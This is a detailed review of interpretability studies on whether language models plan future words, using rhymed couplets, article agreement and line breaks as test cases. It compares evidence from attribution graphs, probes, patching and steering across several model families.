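Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on the carrot couplet. They found which features had led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "rabbit" by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram that traces an output word back to the features that made it more likely. They then changed some of those features and let the model write the line again.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

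In the graph, features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words with a similar sound. These activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activated others that make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

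An attribution graph describes the auxiliary network that supplies the features, so it gives only a hypothesis about how the real model works. The team tested that hypothesis by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit" instead. Maar and colleagues quote an example, "His hunger was a powerful habit". Nainani and colleagues point out that this change shows the "rabbit" features had a causal effect on the output.

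The words in the middle changed too. In a second graph, which started from "like", the same "rabbit" features activated a group of comparison features, which usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced this comparison with wording that suited "habit".

To find out where the plan mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from a different poem, intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

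That position test used a single poem. In a broader test, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". None of the altered lines the team printed rhymes with the first line of its poem, so the injected word evidently overrode the rhyme. One ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as much as the word.

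The 70% figure measures how well an implanted word controls the line, not how often the model plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their auxiliary network may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure also comes from only 25 poems, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 84%.

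### Looking back at the rhyme word

A model can rhyme without storing a plan. Attention gives it access to the last word of the first line, so it can generate most of the second line without regard to rhyme and use that word to select a rhyme only when it nears the end.

This look-back account makes some interventions much less informative than they seem. Replacing the hidden state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from another poem may make the second line end in "appear", but this in effect edits the prompt, just as swapping "Texas" for "California" does.

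The two accounts differ in what we should expect at other places in the network:

| State that researchers replace | If the model stores a plan at the line break | If the model looks back |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme word, early layers | Rhyme changes | Rhyme changes |
| Rhyme word, later layers | Rhyme stays the same | Rhyme changes |
| Line break, later layers | Rhyme changes | Rhyme stays the same |

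The result in the second row depends on the layer at which the rhyme word is changed. Once the relevant information has moved from the rhyme word to the line break, changing the rhyme word at a later layer doesn't alter the information at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found fairly direct evidence of looking back in the larger Qwen3 models. They traced up to 100 rhymes per model. In one, Qwen3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. Attention then brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

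The team also changed the rhyme by multiplying the features for its sound by −3 at the end of the first line, then adding the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their normal strength. Qwen3 14B produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, since a representation at the end of the first line caused a word at the end of the second. But a model that only retrieves the sound from the first line when it reaches the rhyme could produce the same result, because the intervention changes the sound it retrieves.

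Claude's couplet is harder to explain this way, because the "rabbit" features at the line break stood for a word that appeared nowhere in the prompt, and changing them altered the line. Looking back could still explain the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. It may also operate alongside the plan in the others, since Maar and colleagues note that Lindsey's team did not analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line.

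### Reading the rhyme in three model families

In *Where's the Plan?*, two Stanford researchers began by using probes to compare the rhyme word and the line break in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

As a control, they let the models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict the token a certain number of places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead, no layer's probe did better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

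The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model write new ones. They trained probes to predict the last word of the new line. The line break came eight tokens before that word on average, but probes at the line break did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and much better than probes at the first few words of the second line. If information about the rhyme only built up as the model wrote the line, we would expect probes to do better closer to the rhyme.

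This advantage of the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first word after it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

The control shows that a probe can't read every distant word from a model's activations, but this doesn't establish that the model has chosen the rhyme, because the end of a couplet is easier to guess than an arbitrary word eight tokens ahead. A second probe, trained only on the last word of the first line, would show how much of the first probe's score comes from guesses such as "night" after "fright".

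### Moving a rhyme from one poem to another

To find out which positions the models used, the researchers applied activation patching. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first lines were "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both prompts continued with "and hoped that". The other word pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so swapping them changes the sound much more than the sense.

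The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced its hidden state at one position and one layer with the state from the second prompt. They generated 20 completions and counted how many rhymed with the second prompt's word. They repeated this at every layer for all five pairs, which gave 100 completions for each layer and position. In one successful case, the poem about fright continued "and hoped that someone would appear".

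In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, then lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The researchers call this shift a handoff. We would expect it if the model stores something at the line break and later relies on it.

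Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B behaved differently. Patching the rhyme word redirected their output throughout the layers, while patching the line break had almost no effect, so these models seem to look back to the rhyme word.

The researchers also replaced the states at all layers of one position at once. The table gives the percentage of completions that used the new rhyme in the largest model of each family and one smaller model.

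| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3-27B followed the line break in 67% of cases, even though the original rhyme word was still in place and the model could have looked back at "fright" and ended on "night". None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% at that position, including Gemma-3 12B, which followed the rhyme word in 90% of cases. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

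As controls, the researchers replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros in one run and with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather in another. Both replacements produced the new rhyme occasionally at most, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect.

The main weakness is the small number of prompts. Completions of the same prompt are not independent, so the experiment has five independent cases rather than 100, and at layer 33 success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. To account for this, the researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing whole pairs at random, but with only five pairs it may still be too narrow.

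A second method supports the result with more data. The researchers chose ten rhyme sounds, collected 100 prompts for each, and calculated the average difference between the hidden states for two sounds. They then added this difference to a new prompt:

h′ = h + 1.5 × (average state for the new sound − average state for the old sound)

In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it worked only at the rhyme word.

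Gemma-3-27B is probably not unique if we include models outside this set, since Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a clear effect in Gemma2 9B.

### Five attention heads that carry the rhyme

If Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break, some part of the model must move it there. Each layer computes several weighted sums in parallel, called attention heads. The researchers looked for heads that move information from the rhyme word to the line break.

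Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. The researchers therefore ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Three had attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99 on that word. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five together produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

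A stricter version of the test isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads:

1. Run the original prompt with only the state at the rhyme word replaced, and record what each head then outputs at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again, unchanged except that the five heads now give the recorded outputs.

This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% reached by replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and a comparison set of heads linked to the comma had no effect. The feedforward networks also had no effect, so attention appears to be responsible for the change.

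The 90% figure is the best result from several group sizes. The rate was somewhat lower with six to nine heads and fell to 32% with 15. Both numbers in the ratio come from the same five prompt pairs, and the ratio's interval extends above 100%. The claim that a small group of heads carries most of the effect seems well supported, but the exact share does not.

### A stored sound or a chosen word

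The patching shows that Gemma-3-27B uses information stored at the line break, but not what that information is. The researchers picked the five heads for how strongly they attend to the rhyme word, so these heads may only copy the fact that the first line ended in *fear* to the line break. The model could then write most of the second line before choosing "appear", as in the look-back account, except that it would look back at the copy instead of at *fear* itself.

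The scoring can't rule this out, since any word that rhymed with "fear" counted as a success. Lindsey and colleagues' result is more specific because they found and injected features for individual words.

Maar and colleagues tried to control individual words in two Gemma models. They collected first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the next rhyme, and used the average difference between the two groups to steer at the line break. They tested this on the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which allows either ending. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than they had found with rhyme sounds. They suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

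The evidence from open models therefore better supports the claim that they store a sound than the claim that they store a specific word. A stored sound can still guide the line without determining which word the model will use.

### A replication that moved the planning site

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the closest attempt to repeat Anthropic's position test outside the company. Prolepsis is Jacopin's term for a decision that a model makes early and that no later layer corrects. Jacopin used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models with available feature dictionaries. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when it had only one line to follow, so Jacopin gave it poems with three complete lines and most of a fourth. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage", and the model had to supply the next word.

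Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out", added a feature for "around", and repeated this at every position. Intervening at the last position of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about five in 100 million to 0.46, while intervening at any other position barely changed it.

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, called that position the planning site and presented the result as a replication. Jacopin corrected this in July. Anthropic's planning site was the line break, several words before the rhyme, while Jacopin's was immediately before the rhyme, where an added feature can simply make the next word more likely. In later tests, the same intervention at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in these models. The replication therefore shows only that steering works at a single position, which improvisation would explain equally well.

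Jacopin also measured how the intervention changed attention from the last position to "about", the word to rhyme with. Of Gemma's 208 heads, one in layer 21 changed most: its attention to "about" fell from 32% to 27%. Jacopin thinks such heads carry a decision to the output. But the 32% fits the look-back account at least as well, because the model is attending to the word it has to rhyme with just before it needs the rhyme. The measurements for Gemma come from one prompt for each feature dictionary, and in Llama a different head changed most for each prompt. A shift in attention also doesn't establish that the rhyme depends on the head.

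Before using features, Jacopin tried six other methods, including activation patching, and none made the target word the model's top prediction. The April version concluded that planning could not be observed without a feature dictionary. The correction rightly limits this claim to the six methods tested. In *Where's the Plan?*, patching all layers at the rhyme word redirected 59% of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3's completions, although that experiment patched a different position from Jacopin's and counted any word with the right sound as a success.

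### Steering and patching when a whole line remains

If a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin, in *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), therefore cut the prompts off at the last line break, so the models had to write the whole fourth line. The study covered 8,640 lines across Gemma 2 2B (with two feature dictionaries), Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B.

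Steering at the line break strongly affected the next word but not the rhyme several words later. With one of the Gemma dictionaries, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, compared with none without steering. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

Jacopin then patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B, a method that doesn't depend on a dictionary. As in *Where's the Plan?*, the two poems differed only in the last word of the preceding line. Replacing the state at every layer produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The states at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

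This result is somewhat limited because the model produced the expected rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines (28%) without patching. Even a perfect patch might have redirected no more than that, though 11 lines is still far below 357. Jacopin also checked that the procedure did not change rhymes by accident, for example by patching in a state from a poem with the same rhyme. Patching the rhyme word itself, which ought to change the rhyme, would have been a useful further check.

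Jacopin concludes that the plan was "not recovered" rather than "refuted". Claude 3.5 Haiku is presumably much larger than any of these models. Jacopin's result also agrees with *Where's the Plan?*, in which no Gemma-3 model below 27 billion parameters used the line break.

### How strong steering can mislead

To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the model away from the concept rather than just switching the feature off. In an experiment on opposites and synonyms, they had to add features at six times their natural strength, which is less convincing than modest steering would be.

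Researchers also have some freedom to choose the intervention strength that works. Hanna and Ameisen found theirs by manual search. According to Jacopin, Anthropic gave no numerical strength for its position test. Across seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme, Jacopin found that the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold, but only to 0.009, so the model would still almost never have written the word.

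Random features are a good check on such results. In Jacopin's models, they also had their greatest effect at the last position before the output, so a sharp peak at one position is partly a property of steering. Their effect was much smaller, however, reaching probabilities of at most 0.003, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the real features in the two strongest cases. Anthropic's peak is more interesting because it came several words before the word it changed.

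Strong steering can also damage the text. If a model starts repeating itself or drifts away from the poem, the old rhyme may disappear even though no plan has changed. Jacopin found little sign of this in Gemma, where the share of lines that used a word three or more times rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%. The average line did become shorter, falling from 7.4 words to 6.1.

A fluent line can still be scored wrongly. Jacopin's original measure counted any line that ended with the injected word or a rhyme for it, and steering raised the number of successes in Gemma from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of these lines also began with "around". Once Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the last word, there were 20 successes without steering and 4 with it, which reversed the result. Jacopin chose this way of counting after seeing the data, but none of the stricter counts Jacopin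 tried showed a benefit from steering.

Patching doesn't require choosing a strength, because the new state comes from the model's own run on another text. But it can transfer too much, since a state from an unrelated poem carries that poem's subject and tone as well as its rhyme. Both patching studies therefore used prompts that differed in a single word.

### Plans that an intervention can miss

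A feature dictionary may lack the feature that matters, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might. Jacopin used open dictionaries that were far smaller, and searched them for features that directly promote a rhyming word. This method favours features that act just before the output. Lindsey and colleagues instead worked backwards from a word that the model had written, which is more likely to find a feature that acts earlier.

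Attribution graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can show what information attention moved but not why the model attended to a particular place. This omission is serious for rhymes, because the look-back account depends on what makes the model attend to the first line. The graphs also include "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to capture, and researchers can't interpret these.

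Even the follow-up tests depend partly on the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the predicted effects on other features are bound to appear. They consider the effect on the model's output the most important confirmation.

Patching needs no dictionary, but it can miss a plan that the model stores in more than one place. If the model stores the plan at both the rhyme word and the line break, replacing one copy leaves the other intact, and the model may still produce the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues suspect that this is why steering at the line break worked slightly less well than steering at the rhyme word, even in the two Gemma models where it was effective.

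Gemma3 27B could no longer rhyme well when attention to both positions was blocked. It still could with either one blocked, although the middle of the line led up to the rhyme best when both were available. The model therefore has a usable copy in each place, and a test that blocked only one might have suggested that only the other mattered.

The near-zero results at the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 have the same limitation. They show that a changed line break can't override an unchanged rhyme word, but the line break might still serve as a backup. Blocking attention from the second line to the rhyme word would help settle this. If these models rely only on attending back to the rhyme word, they should stop rhyming, even though they can still attend to the line break.

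## Testing whether the planned word shapes the words before it

A model may store a rhyme early and still write most of the line without using it. Backward planning, in which the later word also shapes the words before it, is hard to test in couplets because many different lines can lead to the same rhyme. Researchers have therefore also used simpler cases, such as "an accountant", where only the article has to fit the later word and only "an" is correct.

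### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen compiled 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Each prompt contained one completed example and then a sentence for the model to continue, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". Of the nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an", so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore reported results for "a" and "an" separately.

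Every Qwen3 model chose "a" in over 80% of the sentences that needed it. In sentences that needed "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did somewhat better, and the 14B model chose "an" over 80% of the time.

The smaller models could often produce the right noun. When the team supplied the right article, models above 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time. In a similar task with "is" and "are", small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. They could work out the answer but didn't use it when choosing the word before it.

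To see what the successful models did differently, the team drew attribution graphs. In the accountant sentence, Qwen3 14B had features for accounting active at "is". Those features activated others that promote "a" or "an", which made "an" more likely. The team then used a fixed rule to find such planning features in every sentence. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either directly promoted the planned noun or was most strongly activated by ten passages of which at least five contained that noun.

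The researchers set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". This may be because "a" is the default, which a model can write without considering the noun. If so, a correct "a" is no evidence of planning, even in a model that plans for "an".

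As a control, the team randomly chose the same number of features from those active at the same position. Removing them occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help, so strongly disturbing the model does not alone explain the improvement.

The 4B and 8B models seem to fail because their planning features are not active often enough. They had many such features active when they chose "an" correctly and far fewer when they didn't. The 14B model had many in both cases.

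### Checking that the noun does not promote the article directly

These results may have a simpler explanation. The direction for "accountant" in the hidden states might resemble the direction for "an", since the two often occur together. Boosting "accountant" would then raise the score of "an" directly. Together with the model's general tendency to write an article after "is", that would be enough to produce the right article without an intermediate step from the noun to its article.

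Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while holding the model's other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect on the token scores. Removing the features now did less damage, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the same planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but much less often put an article in front of it.

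This is good evidence of backward planning, though over the shortest possible distance and with only two articles to choose between.

The ability extends unevenly to other kinds of agreement. Results for "is" and "are" were similar to those for articles. In Spanish, where the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the few planning features the team could find had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, which uses measure words between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a set of ten sentences, the team replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, and the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the strongest. The direct effect alone was about half as large, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning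 to their nouns.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning one kind of task at a time, starting with the common and useful cases. A model that plans ahead to choose between "a" and "an" may therefore still not plan its rhymes.

### Ending a line because the next word is too long

Line breaks are another simple case. Emails, legal rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

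In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so it doesn't fit and the model should start a new line first. To do so, the model needs to estimate how much room is left and how long the next word is.

In the attribution graph, the most influential feature promoted a line break and made "aluminum" less likely as the next token. Its two strongest inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching line limit. Features of this type were active only when the next word was too long for the remaining space. Other features were active when the word would just fit, and they made a line break less likely. When the team changed the model's internal count of the characters in the line, its prediction of a line break changed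 accordingly.

As with "an accountant", a word that the model has not yet written affects the token before it. But "aluminum" was already the model's best guess for the next word, and the line break only delays it by one token. The interventions also changed the count rather than the word, so the evidence for the word's role comes mainly from the graph. Replacing the representation of "aluminum" with that of "tin" would test that role more directly, because the line break should disappear if the word's length matters.

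### Moving a rhyme without improving the line

In a couplet, a model could prepare for a word six or eight tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by Qwen3 32B, and asked each model to continue them. At best, steering the rhyme sound changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if words that shared only a vowel also counted.

The steering also changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines departed from the original earlier than randomly sampled unsteered lines did. In the two smallest models, steering made no more difference than random sampling.

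But a different line isn't necessarily a line that suits the new rhyme. The team checked this in four steps:

1. They had the model write one second line normally and another while steering it towards a new rhyme.
2. They removed the last word from both lines.
3. They had the model supply a last word for each, while still steering it towards the new rhyme.
4. They counted how often each line ended in the new rhyme.

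If the steered line had built up to the new rhyme, it should have led to that rhyme more often than the original line did. The two lines led to it about equally often. The larger models showed a slight difference in the expected direction, but the team concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

They also had the model complete both lines without steering. It produced the original rhyme in nearly 100% of the original lines and about 60% of the steered ones. The team had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully. If the model also always picks its most likely word, it will repeat its ending when given the same line, so a score near 100% is little evidence that the original lines suited their rhymes.

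The team found some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few of the graphs for Qwen3 14B contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the team boosted such features in unrelated stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase to accommodate the word. For instance, one story originally had a girl see a cat and start to follow it, but with the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a feature for "dream" sometimes produced "a recurring dream".

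However, only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, made sense and had earlier text that was adapted to fit the word. The features were also set to three to seven times their normal strength. The result fits a model that plans short familiar phrases, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary writing.

### Taking away the first line

Maar and colleagues studied 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each group. They set aside 20 lines per group for testing and had each model continue each test line 50 times.

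Their regeneration test asks whether a second line still leads to its rhyme when the model can no longer see what it has to rhyme with. In one couplet, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continues with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Remove the first line, so that "brick" is no longer in the text.
2. Remove the last word, "trick".
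3. Give the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and let it choose a new last word.
4. Repeat this for many lines and count how often the new word rhymes with "brick".

The model may have written "enduring every" because a word like "trick" can follow it. If so, words ending in "-ick" should follow this phrase more often than they follow lines written to other rhymes. As a baseline, the team measured how often the other rhyme groups appeared by chance. All 23 models scored above this baseline.

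This is evidence that the words in the middle make the rhyme more likely, but a model could produce the same result without planning. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "light" even without the need to rhyme. The chance baseline doesn't account for this, because it doesn't compare lines on the same subject.

Steering gives a better comparison. The team kept the first line but added the average difference between the hidden states for two rhyme groups, then let the model write the second line. Steered towards "-ain", the brick poem could continue "enduring sun and rain". They then removed the first line and the last word as before. The new rhyme came back about as often as the original rhymes had in unsteered lines. The subject of the first line can't explain this, since that line was written for a different rhyme. The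 steering itself may still introduce some subject matter, because the averages are based on poems about different things.

Steering at the last word of the first line affected all the models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, except for the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were poor at rhyming even without steering.

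The regeneration test also doesn't show where in the line the words begin to make the rhyme more likely. The last two or three words may produce the whole effect. To look for earlier effects, Maar and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at every token of the second line. In one example from Gemma3 27B, the most likely next word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all" when they steered from one rhyme to another. Larger models generally had more such changes in a line, but the changes didn't clearly start earlier.

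### Changing an answer before its article

Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using questions with short answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". They paired each noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", then steered each model from one noun towards the other before it began its answer. In all 23 models, the article changed in the expected direction. The noun was harder to change, especially when the question strongly suggested the original answer.

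Because every pair combined an "an" noun with an "a" noun, the steering may have promoted the article directly. Once the model has written "an", "eye" becomes more likely than "heart" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen held other features fixed in their test to rule out this kind of explanation, but this experiment had no equivalent control.

A small experiment on Gemma3 27B comes closer. One question describes 7 keys, of which 4 were lost, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "are 3". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the team added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

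The other questions support this conclusion less strongly. On average, steering from "3" towards "1" produced "is" in only 9.4% of cases. Each answer had ten test questions, so one question with a rate of 93% could account for nearly all of that average. Steering from "1" towards "3" produced "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to "3". This looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a changed plan. The team reasonably calls the evidence suggestive.

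### Labelling many cases as planning or improvisation

Most of these studies begin with a task that seems to call for planning. Nainani and colleagues instead developed a procedure that searches many texts for any word the model might have planned. They used it on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer. A 100-token text therefore has about 43 million combinations of feature and position, too many to test one by one.

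The procedure narrows them down in stages:

1. It finds the features that explain the model's next token. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. It keeps the features that promote a token which appears later in the model's output. Features at the same place that promote the same token form a group of about 50.
3. It steers against each group and keeps those with precursor influence, meaning that the later token disappears and the text leading up to it changes.
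4. It works backwards to find the earliest position at which the group has this effect.
5. It tests the remaining features for improvisation, by steering against them immediately before the later token.

The other features get the label "neither" or "can't say". In one "can't say" case, steering against a minus sign made the model fill the output with quotation marks, which is not evidence for or against a plan.

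In one of their examples, Gemma is writing a program that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks, such as ('English', 88), by mark. It has written `return sorted(marks` and is about to continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. In Python, counting starts at 0, so `x[1]` means the second value in each pair, which is the mark.

While the model was predicting the comma, a group of features at "sorted" already promoted "1" more than any other token. When the team steered against this group, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. This ended the function before "1" appeared, and the program failed its tests because it no longer sorted by mark. The case meets all the requirements, so it counts as planning. On this interpretation, the model writes the comma so that it can write "1" later.

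There is a simpler explanation, though. The model can write the "1" only after the comma, so any disturbance that made it close the bracket instead would also have removed the "1" and everything in between, even if the features had nothing to do with a planned number. Replacing the features for "1" with features for "0" would be a more convincing test. If the model then wrote `x[0]` and kept the rest of the code, we would know that the features represented which value to sort by.

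Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and neither in the remaining 36. Even within one task, the model could plan for one token and improvise the next.

They also gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet. It completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature at any step met both of their requirements for planning. Some features represented sounds, and others represented the idea of having to do something. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them did not change the middle of the line. Gemma therefore appears to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned one for the same couplet, although this is only one poem.

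### Why the teams disagree about couplets

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", while Hanna and Ameisen report that even in Qwen3 14B, "planning multiple tokens ahead is rare". But both teams found that models adapt articles to later nouns, that steering can change a rhyme in advance, and that larger models do better. They mainly disagree about whether the middle of a line adapts to its rhyme.

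The use of different models is part of the explanation. Hanna and Ameisen ran their steering experiments only on Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues also tested Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the two models that responded to steering at the line break. But their Qwen3 models also passed the regeneration test.

The interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features they could identify as rhyme sounds, and they say their rule misses a fair number of these, so part of the old rhyme may have remained. Maar and colleagues used the whole average difference between two groups of poems and chose the layer and position where it worked best. This probably transferred more of the rhyme, along with other properties of the poems.

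Jacopin objects that the size of this average difference varies widely between models. It was 4 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying it by the same factor of 1.5 may have very different effects. Hidden states also differ in size between models, so the comparison may still be fair. However, Jacopin found that even with the size of the change matched, steering made one model rhyme less often and another more often. We should be careful about using these results to rank models.

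The tests of fit seem to matter most, because Maar and colleagues found an effect even without steering. The two tests ask different things of a line:

| | Regeneration test | Comparison of steered and original lines |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model see the first line? | No | Yes |
| Is it steered while it picks the last word? | No | Yes |
| What does the line have to beat? | The chance rate for other rhymes | The original line |

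Suppose that "enduring every" raises the chance of an "-ick" rhyme from 2% to 10% when the model sees nothing else. The line then passes the regeneration test easily. If the model can also see the first line and is being steered towards "-ick", it may produce the rhyme 40% of the time after almost any wording. A small contribution from "enduring every" would be hard to detect. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

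Both results could therefore be correct. Many models write lines that slightly favour their rhymes, but few seem to build a whole line around one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of Hanna and Ameisen's work, describes its definition of planning as "stringent", and the couplet test is stringent too. Someone could settle the matter by running the regeneration test on the lines that Qwen3 wrote when Hanna and Ameisen steered it. If those lines also favoured the new rhyme, the disagreement would be mostly about how strong an effect must be to count as planning.

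### Fitting words to a rhyme without storing it

A line that builds up to its rhyme doesn't show that the model stored a plan, because the model could work out the rhyme again at each word. It could look back at the first line, estimate which rhymes are possible, and choose a next word that leaves room for one of them, much as it can choose "an" by estimating the noun. Suppose the line so far is "And stood for years, enduring" and has to rhyme with "brick". "Trick" is one possibility, and "every" can lead to it, so "every" becomes more likely. At the next step, the model looks back at "brick" again and writes "trick". It can produce "every trick" this way without a hidden state that carries "trick" from the start of the line to the end.

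Maar and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. At every token of the second line, two attention heads read the last word of the first line and the line break after it, although they usually affect the prediction only towards the end. The team ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had with steering. In four examples, this produced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on which word came next. In the brick poem, it was enough to make the model favour "sun and rain" over "every trick".

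So the same two heads can supply the rhyme both for the last word and for the words just before it. But they attend to the line break as well as the rhyme word, and Gemma2 9B is one of the models with usable information at the line break. The model may therefore store the rhyme sound there and still work out a suitable word from scratch at each step.

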